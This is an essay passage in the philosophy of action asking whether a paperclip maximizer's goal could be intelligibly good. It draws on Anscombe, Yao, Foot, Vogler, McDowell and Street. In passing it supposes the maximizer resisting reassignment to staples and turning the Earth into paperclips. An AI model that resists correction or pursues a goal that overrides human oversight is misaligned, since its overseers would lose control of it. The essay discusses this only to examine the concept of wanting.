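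Anscombe thought that "For no particular reason" answers the question "Why?" rather than rejecting it. It is a good answer from someone who has been doodling, but she denied that it makes sense everywhere. If a man hunts out all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof, and says he had no particular reason, we know what his words mean but cannot understand him. She also thought that if nobody ever had any other answer, neither the question nor intentional action would exist.

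Most answers to "Why?" lead to a further "Why?" Anscombe's example is a man who moves his arm to work a pump, and works the pump to poison the people in a house. A paperclip maximizer could answer in the same way until the questions reached the paperclips. At that point, "no particular reason" would be a poor answer. It makes sense as an answer about doodling but not about carrying green books up to a roof, and decades of industrial planning look much more like carrying the books.

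### A saucer of mud and a pin

Anscombe rejected the view that anything at all can be an object of desire. She challenged anyone who held it to tell somebody "I want a saucer of mud" or "I want a twig of mountain ash", and then to explain that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. A listener who took him seriously would try to find out in what respect the mud was desirable. Perhaps it was a symbol, or perhaps he wanted something to call his own. If he answered that philosophers had shown such explanations to be unnecessary, he would be talking nonsense.

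A description that satisfies the listener is a *desirability characterization*. It shows what is good about the thing wanted, so there is no further reason to ask "What for?" A man who says he is swimming because the water is pleasant has given one, and asking him what is good about pleasure would miss the point.

Many wants pass this test, because the person only has to see the thing wanted "under the aspect of some good". The good need not be moral, and the thing need not really have it. A desirability characterization also doesn't compel anyone to want the thing. I can agree that a swim would be pleasant and still stay on the beach.

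But Anscombe limited the mistakes a person can make. In a passage discussed in *On Desiring the Desirable* (Bond, 1981), she says that the good the agent sees in the thing "must really be one of the many forms of good". Safety is a form of good, so a man can want a twig of mountain ash because he wrongly believes it keeps witches away. He can't want it because it points north, if all he means is that pointing north is good in itself.

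This limit narrows the gap between premises (2) and (3), which arose because an agent might mistakenly think paperclips are good. An agent that wrongly believed paperclips relieved pain could intelligibly want them. But unlike a paperclip maximizer, which has no such belief, this agent would want paperclips only as a means and would lose interest once it learned that they don't relieve pain.

Anscombe's own examples resemble the paperclip case. She imagined someone who says he wants a pin for fun. People would expect him to make it at least dimly plausible that there was some fun in it. She also considered a man whose object is a collection of bits of bone, each three inches long. We would need to hear what there was to be said for such a collection before we could understand it as something to aim at, and she pointed out that real collectors don't say they just happen to want these things.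 For the same reason, she would not be satisfied to learn that paperclips please the maximizer, and would want to know what was pleasant about them.

Creatures that cannot talk can still want things on Anscombe's account. She called trying to get something the primitive sign of wanting, and a Humean might agree, but she added that only creatures with sensation can show it. A cat stalking a bird cannot tell us why, but we can easily answer for it, whereas nobody can answer for the maximizer.

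### Whether making paperclips could befit a paperclip maximizer

Anscombe accepted some very strange answers to "What for?", so her refusal of the mud may look arbitrary. In *Paradise Lost*, Milton's Satan says "Evil be thou my good", and he seems to want evil simply because it is evil. (Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, remarks on how much later debate grew out of her few comments on this line.) Anscombe allowed that someone might say that the good of a thing is that it's bad, but she thought one could then ask what the good is of its being bad. Satan can reply that goodness is slavish and inglorious, and that by rejecting it he keeps his will free. Anyone can see the appeal of freedom, so the questions end there. Anscombe wrote *bonum est multiplex*, meaning that good takes many forms.

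In Anscombe's other example, which Pauer-Studer and Velleman (2010) quote at length in *Distortions of Normativity*, some Nazis are caught in a trap and are sure to be killed. Near them is a compound full of Jewish children, and one of the Nazis sets up a mortar. He chooses the site because it has the right features, and a mortar because it is the best way to kill the children. Asked why he wants to kill them, he says that "it befits a Nazi" to spend his last hour doing so. Anscombe held that after this answer there is no use in asking "What for?" again, although one can still attack his reasoning on other grounds.

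Pauer-Studer and Velleman think Anscombe's flippant tone mocked philosophers' casual use of Nazis as examples. Their own work on the moral psychology of the perpetrators helps explain why the answer works. Executioners regarded the killing as an onerous duty, and the regime they served relied on perverted notions of duty, honour and loyalty. The man with the mortar is about to commit an atrocity, but he sees it as honourable, and we can understand caring about honour.

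When Anscombe's Nazi says what befits a Nazi, his answer is informative because being a Nazi involves a picture, however vile, of how such a man ought to live and die. A machine could similarly answer that it befits a paperclip maximizer to make paperclips. If a paperclip maximizer is just anything with that final goal, though, this means only that making paperclips suits something bent on making them, which is no more informative than "I just want to."

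We could understand what the machine wants if we supposed that it takes pride in doing the work its engineers built it for, as a good craftsman might, because doing one's job well is a form of good. But that machine would no longer want the same thing as the maximizer Bostrom described. If the engineers reassigned it to staples, it would have a reason to start making them, whereas the maximizer would resist the change. The maximizer would also have itself melted down if a rival factory could make more paperclips from the steel than it could, while a machine that took pride in its work might well object.

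Adapting Satan's "Evil be thou my good" to paperclips has the same result. "Paperclips be thou my good" makes some sense as defiance by an agent that wants to prove nobody can tell it what to value. But that agent wants its freedom, and choosing thumbtacks would have served its purpose just as well.

### Making sense to others and making sense to oneself

Boswell, in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, distinguishes two senses in which philosophers have used "intelligibility." Anscombe's sense concerns whether an agent can be interpreted as wanting something at all. Boswell compares a failure of this kind to the way "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is unintelligible. The other sense, which owes more to Quinn, concerns whether the agent sees any point in what it is doing.

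Boswell's main example is a man called Dave, who told his story on the radio. Late one night on a quiet street, Dave saw a car coming, and it occurred to him that he should kneel in front of it. The thought seemed to make perfect sense, so he knelt. The car stopped just short of him, and the driver got out and demanded to know what he was doing. Dave had no idea, and 25 years later he still didn't. Boswell then imagines that therapy uncovers Dave's repressed fear of looking like a failure to his father, and reveals that the kneeling was a kind of prayer for forgiveness. That discovery would help other people interpret what Dave did, but he would still have seen no point in it at the time.

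Defenders of the *guise of the good*, the thesis that an agent sees whatever it desires or does for a reason as good in some respect, often claim that it explains why actions done for reasons make sense to the people who do them. On their view, an action makes sense to someone if it seems good to her. Kieran Setiya objected in 2010 that seeming good is not enough. He borrowed an example from Joseph Raz, who said that he could not choose to have coffee for the reason that he loves Sophocles. Setiya imagines somebody explaining a woman's coffee drinking this way. When the listener protests that it makes no sense, the speaker insists that it does, because the woman thinks her love of Sophocles is a reason to drink coffee. This doesn't help the listener understand why she drinks it, just as Dave's thought that he should kneel did not explain his kneeling.

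Boswell replies that the agent has to see some specific good in the action. If the woman thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles, we may wonder how she came to think so, but we know what she is trying to do. He contrasts her with Philip Clark's example of a man who spray-paints his left shoe to make it slightly heavier than the right one, and who gives no further reason. The man is correct about the weight, but he isn't making art, and nobody is going to weigh his shoes as part of a game, so we still don't know what good the extra weight is supposed to do.

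Boswell explains why "because it's good" is no help by comparing action with belief. A belief is supposed to be true, but "because it's true" is not a reason for believing anything. A reason has to be more particular, such as a piece of evidence. Similarly, an action done for a reason is supposed to have something in its favour, and calling it good just repeats this.

This explanation of the coffee may seem to leave the honour just as puzzling. Boswell admits that the woman's theory of honour is odd, but he thinks that a story about how she arrived at it through ordinary psychology would explain what is still puzzling. I find this convincing for Sophocles, where honour plays a familiar role, but it is less clear what the corresponding story for paperclips would be.

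A maximizer cannot make its work intelligible to itself by tagging paperclips "to be maximized", just as "I should" did not make Dave's kneeling intelligible. It is also not enough for the maximizer's drive toward paperclips to present them in a favourable light. Boswell argues that the specific good has to be part of what the agent thinks, not just a feature of how it is motivated.

His conclusion, however, is narrower than premise (2). He limits what can count as acting for a reason in a full-blooded sense, but he grants that the Dave in the imagined therapy has motivating reasons in his unconscious beliefs and drives. A maximizer that saw no point in paperclips might therefore still want them, though it would not be making them for a reason in the full-blooded sense.

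### Wanting what seems bad

Some philosophers reject the guise of the good, the view that people want only what they see some good in. Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, quotes Michael Stocker's 1979 verdict that it is "clearly and simply false". Stocker relied on realistic descriptions of people. Someone in a foul or desperate mood, for example, may want to destroy a thing he treasures, and may choose whatever strikes him as a bad thing to do. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, counts Rosalind Hursthouse and Setiya among the other objectors, and suggests that they all object because they think human action isn't always so straightforward.

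Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, complained that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he regards it or its consequences as desirable. He doubted that a capacity as general as agency could require such a narrow outlook. He held that to want something is to treat it as something to bring about, which he distinguished from judging it worth bringing about. He also thought Anscombe had made Satan too nice, because if Satan is really after freedom, he still loves the good and is only mistaken about where to find it.

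Defenders usually reply that the person in the foul mood does see some good in the destruction, such as a chance to exercise his power. Taliaferro and Knuths defend the looser thesis that people do what appears to them good or least bad. They think this makes wrongdoing intelligible without making it less horrific. Fremstedal (2023), in *Demonic despair under the guise of the good*, draws on Kierkegaard and Anscombe to argue against Velleman. Velleman may be closer to his opponents than he looks, since Gregory notes that he seems to accept something like the "guise of reasons", the thesis that we desire to act only in ways we believe we have normative reason to act.

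Stocker's cases are no better a defense of the maximizer than Smith's vase-smasher was. Even if the man in the foul mood sees no good in what he does, his want, unlike the maximizer's, still depends on what is good and bad. Velleman's general doubt is a better defense, because skill at planning does not obviously involve any view about what is worthwhile.

### Whether the requirement is only formal

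One can also reply to Stocker that his examples are irrelevant, because the guise of the good describes the form of human action and does not limit what people can want. Yao finds this reading in an essay by Matthew Boyle and Douglas Lavin, and refers to Candace Vogler for further discussion.

Boyle and Lavin distinguish something that moves itself from something moved by other forces, like a leaf in the wind. They argue that we can draw this distinction only by thinking of the mover as a certain form of thing, with a standard of goodness that belongs to that form. An explanation of what a person does must therefore mention what she represents as worth pursuing, not just an inner state that caused her body to move. But they say they are investigating only the form of the concept *good* and its role in practical thought, and that what things are good is a separate inquiry. On this reading,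 "good" marks the place that an end occupies in an agent's thinking, whatever the end may be.

Frey (2023) connects acting with seeing good just as tightly. She holds that knowing what one is doing is the same as knowing the supposed good of doing it, and that we can set out an action as a practical syllogism, an argument whose premises show what that good is. We can easily write one for the maximizer: there should be more paperclips; this wire would make more paperclips; so the maximizer buys the wire.

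A formal reading can even explain what is wrong with the saucer of mud. Sergio Tenenbaum points out that a saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs, so "I want a saucer of mud" is incomplete in the way that "I believe a saucer of mud" is. James Lenman concludes that anyone who wants something very weird should state it in propositional form, and Hubin gave Scarlet much the same advice. The maximizer's goal, that there be as many paperclips as possible, is already a complete proposition.

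### Yao's argument for a limit on content

Yao argues that a purely formal thesis cannot do the job for which most people want the guise of the good. Her argument runs roughly like this:

- People find the thesis attractive because it separates motivations that we can understand as desires from motivations that we cannot, such as the urge to have a saucer of mud.
- The separation matters because of how we respond to one another. When we understand what someone wants, we can resent him, admire him or criticize him. When we can't, we withdraw these responses and try to manage, treat or study him, or just keep our distance.
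- Learning that the man regards having mud as good in itself does not bring the responses back. He is exactly as baffling as before.
- So if the thesis is to mark this separation, the good that an agent sees must be one that a human being could plausibly take to be good.

The second step comes from P. F. Strawson, who called responses such as resentment and indignation "reactive attitudes" and contrasted them with an "objective" stance, from which we may still feel fear or pity. Yao supports the third step by imagining that the man wants his twig of mountain ash so that he can lean it against his house, and that he regards leaning it there as a final good. We would then ask what was good about leaning it there.

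Yao also argues that perfect self-control, endorsement of one's own goal and excitement about it do little to make a strange urge intelligible, though a paperclip maximizer could have all three. The man with the green books could have perfect control, working carefully and stopping whenever he chooses, but we understand him much less well than an artist who cannot stop to eat or sleep until she has finished. A man with a yen to drink paint becomes more baffling when we hear that he identifies with the yen. Excitement about paperclips would satisfy Smithies and Weiss, but Yao thinks that excitement about putting green books on a roof explains very little.

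Knowing how a goal arose might also help us understand it. Setiya discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a man who puts a coin in a pencil sharpener to get a drink. Setiya thinks we can understand this as an action once we learn that someone conditioned the man to do it. Yao thinks this history only strengthens the impression that the man is operating like a mechanism. They would presumably disagree in the same way about a machine whose training left it with a drive to make paperclips.

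### The shiny, the huge and the dirt-eater

Yao argues that the guise of the good must restrict content, but she then rejects the guise of the good itself. She agrees that desire has limits, but she thinks they are set by what human beings find *naturally attractive*, a wider category than what they take to be good. If someone says she wants a thing "because it's so shiny!" or "because it's so huge!", we understand her immediately, without having to suppose that she thinks size or shine is good. Attractions can also be quite refined. A person can learn to tell real charm in conversation from flattery, and her taste for charming people can improve, without her deciding that charm is good for anything.

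Yao calls things outside these limits "adesirable". Unlike undesirable things, they need not be bad. She takes the idea from Aristotle's remarks on "beastly" states, which he thought less grave than vice but more frightening. Some of his examples are horrible, but others, such as plucking out hairs and eating dirt, are fairly harmless. Yao adds some of her own, including rubbing one's face along the northeast sides of buildings and endlessly counting blades of grass. Counting the grains of sand on Boracay, as Bostrom's agent does, would also fit on her list.

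Yao's limit excludes the paperclip maximizer's goal, but by a fairly narrow margin, perhaps narrower than she would like. Paperclips are shiny, and a planet's worth of them would be huge. Yao would count an agent's love of the shine or the size as intelligible. But that agent would not be a paperclip maximizer. It would be just as happy with ball bearings, and if it loved the shine, it would lose interest in paperclips made of dull plastic. The maximizer is indifferent to the shine, and it cares about size only as a measure of how many paperclips there are.

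The appeal to reactive attitudes is the part of Yao's argument that transfers least easily to a machine. Most people would fear a paperclip maximizer and try to switch it off, but few would resent it as they might resent an AI bent on revenge. Yao would predict this. But we don't resent cats or newborn babies either, and they want milk. So a thing can want something, in at least one ordinary sense, without being a fit target for resentment.

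Yao can accept this, because she is writing about the kind of desire that moves rational agents whom we can hold to account. She allows that other mental states also move people, and that someone might call them desires. So her version of premise (2) is true of a special class of wants. The objection works only if premise (1) concerns the same class, and her argument gives no reason to think that every final goal must belong to it.

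### What the objection would need

Defenders of the objection face a dilemma about premise (2). If the requirement is formal, an agent meets it by treating something as the end of its practical thinking, and the maximizer treats more paperclips that way. A formalist might add that only self-conscious thinkers, or only living things, can have such ends. That could exclude some machines, but it would exclude them whatever their goals were, and the objection was supposed to depend on the goal being paperclips. So on this reading premise (3) is false, because more paperclips can be "intelligibly good" in the only sense the requirement involves.

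If Yao is right that the requirement restricts what can be wanted, bare paperclips fail it. But her restriction comes from what attracts human beings, as she says throughout. Eating dirt is one of Aristotle's beastly desires, though earthworms do it routinely. If worms normally eat something that humans can't desire, it's hard to see why the limits of human attraction should apply to a mind that doesn't share our bodies or history. At most, we could conclude that no human being could want paperclips as the maximizer does.

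A defender of the objection needs a limit on what can be wanted that holds for every possible agent because of what wanting is. One possible limit comes from Anscombe, who required the good that an agent sees to be "one of the many forms of good" and did not say that it had to be a human form. If a single set of such forms applies to all agents and has no place for paperclips, the objection succeeds. But she gave no complete list, and taking seriously her remark that good is multiform makes it harder to show that any list is complete.

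Another possible source of the limit is interpretation. Yao quotes Talbot Brewer's suggestion that when we try to see something as an agent, we have to assume "a partial community of shared or at least mutually intelligible values". This may be true of any interpreter trying to understand any agent, in which case the limit wouldn't depend on human biology. But it would then vary with the interpreter, and a second paperclip maximizer would have no trouble understanding the first.

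Oderberg gives the guise of the good a more ambitious foundation, a general theory of goodness that covers every living thing. He defines goodness as the fulfilment of appetite, in the scholastic sense of a tendency that belongs to a thing's nature, so human beings have an appetite for knowledge as much as for food. The guise of the good follows almost automatically from this definition. The theory avoids Yao's reliance on human attraction, but it does not obviously show that paperclips cannot be good for a maximizer. If a maximizer has a nature, making paperclips seems to be the tendency that belongs to it, and its paperclips would then be good for it. If it has no nature, because it is an artifact and not alive, nothing is good for it in Oderberg's sense, and a machine built to cure cancer would be no more able to want anything than one built to make paperclips.

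## What neo-Aristotelians and Humeans count as a reason

Premise (3) of the objection says that nothing is intelligibly good about there being as many paperclips as possible. Whether that is true depends on what standard of goodness applies to a paperclip maximizer. Yao's standard depends on what attracts human beings, so a machine's goal could fail it and still make sense to some other kind of agent. Neo-Aristotelians have two better candidates. Philippa Foot based goodness on how a kind of living thing lives, and Candace Vogler has revived a medieval division of reasons that might cover every rational agent. Humeans about reasons, such as Sharon Street, think the only standard that applies to an agent comes from its own values.

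### Foot on pride and praise

In "Moral Beliefs" (1959), Foot attacked the view that a judgment counts as moral because of the attitude behind it, whatever the judgment is about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she compared calling something good with being proud of it. A woman who believes her pumpkin has won a prize can be proud of that, but once she learns that someone else's won, she can't intelligibly stay proud. Foot concluded that "even feelings are logically vulnerable to facts".

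She then imagined a man who says that clasping one's hands three times an hour is a duty, and who praises people for doing it. She thought nobody could regard the clasping as morally good unless something in the background connected it with human good or harm.

A machine that praised other machines for making paperclips would be in the same position. But Foot's conclusion is about moral judgment, and a maximizer need not praise anyone for making paperclips or think of making them as a duty. To support premise (3), she would have to show that merely wanting something also requires a connection with somebody's good.

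Another argument in "Moral Beliefs" does apply to a maximizer. Foot claimed that everyone has a reason to avoid injury, because we need working limbs to carry out our purposes. A maximizer likewise has a reason to keep its arms and sensors working. But it has that reason only if it has a use for them, and we can't infer from it whether the maximizer has a reason to make paperclips.

Foot changed her mind twice about how moral reasons depend on desires. In 1972 she argued that moral considerations give a person reasons only if she has certain desires, such as a desire to help others, and that a rational person might lack them. She wrote that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it can be "convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She still thought that self-interest gave everyone reasons. In her last work she no longer thought that moral reasons depend on such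 desires, and argued that what counts as reasoning well depends on what kind of creature is reasoning.

### Goodness for a kind of living thing

Foot's late theory, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), draws on the ideas of her student Michael Thompson, who set them out at length in *Life and Action* (2008). It starts from the idea of a life-form, which is roughly a species considered as a way of living. We can't tell what an organism is doing without some idea of its life-form. To eat, for instance, a creature has to take in something that normally nourishes its kind and absorb it in a way that gets the nourishment out. Taking in material that happens to keep the creature going isn't enough.

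We describe a life-form through general truths, such as "wolves hunt in packs", which can hold even when most individuals don't fit them. Thompson points out that "mayflies breed shortly before they die" is true, although most mayflies die before they breed.

These general truths about a kind set a standard for its individual members. Foot judges a feature by the part it plays in the life of the kind. A blue tit without the usual blue patch on its head is not defective if it can live as blue tits do, but a wolf that eats with the pack and never joins the hunt is defective.

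Foot then applies the standard to practical reason. Other animals go for the good things they see, but human beings go for what they see *as* good, so reasoning about what to do is part of how we live, and we can do it well or badly. She called the things our way of life depends on "Aristotelian necessities". In an example that The Philosophers' Magazine quotes, we need a stranger who finds us asleep not to think it all right to kill us or take our tools. People who ignore such needs reason badly, however many of their desires they satisfy. Foot thought that human good differs from the good of plants and animals, so reasoning well does not require all of us to aim at surviving and reproducing. In her view, being unable to reproduce is a defect in a human being, but choosing not to have children need not be.

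On this view, a woman who wanted nothing but paperclips would have a defective will. She would betray a friend or steal a sleeping stranger's tools for one more paperclip, and her efficiency would not excuse her. Premise (3) requires a similar judgment about a machine, which is much harder to justify.

### A maximizer with no life-form

A paperclip maximizer is presumably an artifact, but Thompson's theory is about living things. A fern brings about its own growth, which blight can distort. A trash heap also grows, but it cannot grow wrongly. If a maximizer's expansion across the Earth is like the growth of a trash heap, no natural standard applies to the maximizer, and nothing is good or bad for it in Foot's sense.

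This makes premise (3) true too easily. Paperclips would neither benefit nor harm the maximizer, and Foot would have no grounds for calling its reasoning defective. As with Oderberg's theory, the result would be the same whatever the machine's goal.

Artifacts do have standards, which come from what people make them for. A knife that won't cut is a bad knife. In Bostrom's story the programmers made a mistake, so the maximizer is faulty by their standard, but the same machine would be a success if someone had built it to maximize paperclips. A machine that is faulty in this sense may still have a goal, and the programmers' complaint is that it has the wrong one.

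A defender of premise (3) could instead argue that even if nothing is good *for* the maximizer, it might care about what is good for other things, as people care about oak trees. We could then understand a machine that wanted as many healthy oaks as possible. Paperclips, however, aren't alive, so nothing is good for them. This argument is better because it explains what is wrong with paperclips in particular, but it still doesn't account for ends that benefit nobody. People have wanted to finish a cathedral or leave a mountain unclimbed without supposing that this would be good for the cathedral or the mountain.

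### The first member of a new kind

Suppose instead that the maximizer does have a life-form. It could be the only thing with that life-form, because on Thompson's view we presuppose a life-form whenever we see something as an organism, even the first or last of its kind. Its lack of an evolutionary past need not matter either, since Foot distinguishes an adaptation, which has a place in the history of a species, from a function, which has a place in the lives of its members at a certain time (quoted in Hendley 2009, *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*).

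We could then write the natural history of the new kind. The paperclip maximizer seeks out iron ore, smelts it, draws it into wire, bends the wire into paperclips, and repairs its arms so that it can make more. By this standard, a maximizer that gave up paperclips for chess would be sick, like a wolf that no longer hunted. On Foot's view, practical rationality is relative to a species, so a healthy maximizer would be reasoning well when it turned the Earth into paperclips. Premise (3) would therefore be false on neo-Aristotelian grounds. Foot could still say that human beings reason well when they try to stop the maximizer, just as they do when they fight a plague of locusts.

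Bare paperclips probably couldn't be the good of a kind, though. What living things make usually has a use in their lives. Spiders spin webs to catch flies, and bowerbirds build bowers to attract mates. A maximizer reverses this, because it lives for its paperclips and would let a rival factory melt it down for steel to make more paperclips. Salmon die after spawning, but they leave more salmon. If paperclips hatched into new maximizers, they would have a place in the life of the kind, but then the maximizer would have a use for them.

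Hendley's notes include Rosalind Hursthouse's more definite version of Foot's standard. Hursthouse judges whether sophisticated animals live well by four ends: survival, the continuance of the species, characteristic pleasure and freedom from pain, and, for social animals, the good functioning of the group. Making paperclips serves none of these as such. But Foot thought that human good goes beyond survival and reproduction, and Hendley finds her somewhat vague about what else it includes. If human beings can properly devote their lives to number theory, Foot would need a further argument to show that no other kind of being could properly devote its life to paperclips.

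Having only one specimen is also a problem. We can distinguish a fern's own growth from growth caused by blight because we know how ferns live. With a lone maximizer, the evidence fits both "it makes paperclips" and "it looks after factories, and this one has developed an obsession". It is flourishing on the first description and ill on the second. Neo-Aristotelians could say that reflection on the whole pattern of its life would decide between them, but that pattern consists of making paperclips, which is consistent with both descriptions.

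### The useful, the pleasant and the fitting

Vogler's *Reasonably Vicious* (2002) suggests a standard that does not mention species. Following Thomas Aquinas, she divides reasons for acting by whether they show an action to be useful, pleasant or fitting. As her title implies, people can have such reasons for behaving very badly.

Anscombe seems to have had something similar in mind when she gave "suits", "befits" and "pleasant" as words that can put an end to asking "What for?" Lawrence (2004), in *Reason, Intention, and Choice*, suggests that her "suits" corresponds to Aristotle's word for what is beneficial or advantageous, and "befits" perhaps to his word for what is seemly. Vogler was writing about people, but her division is general enough to try applying to a machine.

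Usefulness can't be the maximizer's reason for wanting paperclips, because it wants them as a final goal. It might use some to clip its blueprints together, but that would not explain why it wants more paperclips than it has blueprints.

Pleasure is a more promising reason. Acting for pleasure need not mean seeking a separate feeling, since someone who enjoys chess simply wants to play. A maximizer might enjoy making paperclips in the same way. But its goal is for paperclips to exist, whether or not it makes them. If a rival could use its wire more efficiently, the maximizer would hand over the wire and give up the pleasure of making paperclips. It could still be pleased that the paperclips existed, but we would then want to know what was pleasant about that, as Anscombe did with the man who wanted a pin.

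An action can also be fitting, but only relative to something else, such as an occasion, an office or a friendship. "It befits a paperclip maximizer" explained nothing in the last section because being a maximizer consisted only in having the goal. But suppose a society of these machines made one paperclip to welcome each new machine and another to mark its breakdown. We could understand those paperclips. We would also expect there to be a right number of them, so that a thousand for one breakdown would be vulgar. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible lacks the limit that fittingness requires.

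Aristotle made a related complaint in the *Politics* about people who pile up money without limit. He thought wealth was a set of tools for living well, and that such people had forgotten what the tools were for. The complaint works less well against goals pursued for their own sake. We can understand someone who wants as much knowledge as possible, or as little suffering. The lack of a limit is a problem for the maximizer only because we can't say what one more paperclip would add.

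Bare paperclips therefore fit none of the three headings, which is the best support for premise (3). But the headings may not cover everything that an agent could intelligibly want. Lawrence imagines someone who says of the people who harmed his child that he just wants them to suffer. He sees nothing good in their suffering and expects no satisfaction from it, yet we understand him very well. Lawrence doubts that a person must see what he wants as good, and he thinks this example may count even against the weaker claim that the person must find it attractive.

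The maximizer cannot use this father's explanation, which refers to somebody's past action. Lawrence notes that Anscombe required a desirability characterization only where the agent has a purpose, not for every reason for acting. The maximizer acts only for a purpose, so the requirement applies to it. But Lawrence also reads Anscombe as allowing that a description may end the "Why?" questions for one person and not for another. If that is right, "there will be more paperclips" might end them for a maximizer, and Vogler's headings would describe only where they end for people.

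### McDowell's rational wolf

John McDowell's "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995) argues against the approach that *Natural Goodness* later took. McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. Wolves need to cooperate in hunting, and an ordinary wolf joins in. The rational wolf can think of alternatives, such as idling through the hunt and taking a share of the meat anyway. If it asks why it should help, the fact that wolves need to cooperate doesn't answer its question. What is true of wolves in general may not be true of this wolf, just as a particular person may not have 32 teeth even though human beings have 32 teeth. And even if this wolf did need the pack, it could still ask whether to act on that need.

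McDowell still thought that ethical reasons were open to criticism. In his view, a good upbringing gives human beings a "second nature" that enables them to recognize these reasons, and they can criticize any of them by relying on others. But they cannot set all of these reasons aside and check them against facts about the species. Hendley replies that McDowell's objections clarify which of Foot's ideas we can defend but do not justify rejecting her view. He thinks McDowell himself needs something like her naturalism to reassure us that ethical reasons are real. Micah Lott, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a related defence, arguing that human nature sets standards for our reasoning but does not directly determine our actions.

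Even if these replies protect Foot's account of human beings, the example of the rational wolf weakens the case for premise (3). A rational wolf can ask whether to do what wolves need, and a rational machine could presumably ask the same about the needs of any kind, including its own. So the fact that no known kind needs bare paperclips does not show that nobody could have them as an end.

The wolf example also raises a problem for treating the maximizer as a member of a new kind. The fact that its kind makes paperclips does not settle what the maximizer should do, just as the needs of the pack do not settle what the wolf should do. If the maximizer can reason, it can step back from its drive and ask why it should go on. A neo-Aristotelian may hope that it would then find no reason to make paperclips and lose interest.

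McDowell's view of reflection does not support this hope. He holds that anyone who steps back to reflect has to rely on considerations she already recognizes. If he is right, the maximizer will rely on considerations about paperclips, because it recognizes no others. It will observe that there would be fewer paperclips if it stopped making them, and it may also observe that reflecting uses electricity that could go toward making more.

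Arguably, this agent has not really stepped back, and so does not reason in McDowell's sense. That would make it more like the ordinary wolf than the rational one, but it could still want something, as ordinary wolves want meat.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Humeans about reasons start from what the agent already cares about, not from kinds or lists of goods. Parfit thought this led to absurd results. His example, which Bostrom later borrowed, was a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

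Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would book a very painful operation for a Tuesday to avoid a much milder one on the Wednesday, even though he knows how much it will hurt and that he is the one who will feel it. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. If his reasons depend on his desires, and he has no desire now to avoid pain on Tuesday, it is hard to say what is wrong with his choice. The case is part of Parfit's broader objection that desire-based theories cannot account for our intuitions about future reasons. Shemmer (2019) discusses this objection in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*.

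Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) defends the man. According to her theory, Humean constructivism, an agent has reason to do whatever follows from its own values together with the non-evaluative facts. Reasoning by itself commits nobody to any particular values. Her theory therefore allows for *ideally coherent eccentrics*, agents whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly and rest on no factual mistake. Her critics offer such agents as counterexamples. One is Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who aims to make other people suffer. Street thought these agents seem absurd largely because we imagine them in so little detail. She argued that once we work out what a coherent one would have to be like, it looks very unlike us but not obviously mistaken.

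*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) reports how Street applied this method to a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. If his preferences change at midnight, he will try on Tuesday to undo the arrangements he made on Monday. To avoid this conflict, Street supposes that he stays indifferent on Tuesdays too. She imagines a creature called Indy who, perhaps because of an odd evolutionary history, periodically feels detached from any pain, as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals. These periods happen to coincide with Tuesdays, so it seems quite sensible for Indy to book a painful operation for a Tuesday.

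Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he no longer minded pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. So his preference depends on whether he is detached from the pain, not on what day it is. Chappell then offers him a choice between two sessions in an experience machine. On Tuesday the machine would make him believe it was Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach, and then cause him intense suffering. On Wednesday it would cause only moderate suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

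This is a good objection to Street's example. Indy seemed reasonable because he was avoiding suffering, which everyone understands, and the Tuesdays had almost nothing to do with it.

### Imagining the maximizer in full

The usual picture of a paperclip maximizer also lacks detail, and, following Street, we should be careful not to fill it in with a human obsessive who has thrown away his friends and his health. The maximizer has never had a friend. It doesn't get lonely, bored or tired, and it isn't missing out on music, because nothing in it could respond to music. It knows what people use paperclips for and how it came to have its goal. None of its values conflict, and no fact it could learn would change them. Imagined like this, it no longer seems to be wasting its life, because there is no other life it would be better off leading.

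We can use Chappell's objection to check whether we have given the maximizer a more familiar goal without noticing. Suppose we imagined it taking delight in each new paperclip, and we now offer it two options. In the first, it gets a trillion extra paperclips, but we remove its delight and convince it that they don't exist. In the second, it gets no extra paperclips but all the delight of believing in a trillion. A real maximizer would choose the first. If the delight was what made its goal understandable, we are now as puzzled as we were at the start.

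In another respect, the maximizer is easier to defend than Parfit's man. He cares about pain in general but makes an exception for pain on Tuesdays, which nothing about the pain explains. Critics can call this exception arbitrary by appealing to his own concern about pain. The maximizer has no broader concern, such as one for stationery in general, to which it makes an exception, so critics need a standard from outside its concerns to call its goal arbitrary. A Humean could therefore agree with Parfit about the man, on the ground that his concern for his own suffering ought to extend to all of it, and still defend the maximizer's goal.

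Imagining the maximizer in full, as Street does, removes our grounds for thinking that it has made a mistake, but doesn't help us say what is good about paperclips. Street can reply that there is nothing more to say. On her theory, paperclips are valuable from the maximizer's point of view if their value follows from what it already values, and no other point of view could override this. Her reply gives us grounds to reject premise (3) only if we already accept her theory.

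### Which judgments to keep

Neo-Aristotelians will answer that Street starts from a theory of reasons when she should start from judgments about cases. In an essay reprinted in *Moral Philosophy*, Foot asks how it can be rational to act justly when there are plain reasons against it and "no ulterior reason for being just". Her example is a farm boy from the Sudetenland whom the Nazis condemned to death because he would not join the SS. She was surer that he chose well than she was of any theory of rationality, and she would reject a theory that made his choice look doubtful. She could say the same about Street's eccentrics, arguing that if Humean constructivism implies that a coherent Caligula has reason to torture people, we should give it up.

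Foot took part of her argument from Quinn. He objected that if being rational means satisfying one's preferences, whatever they are, then rationality requires a cruel man to be good at cruelty. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that practical rationality is a sort of master virtue.

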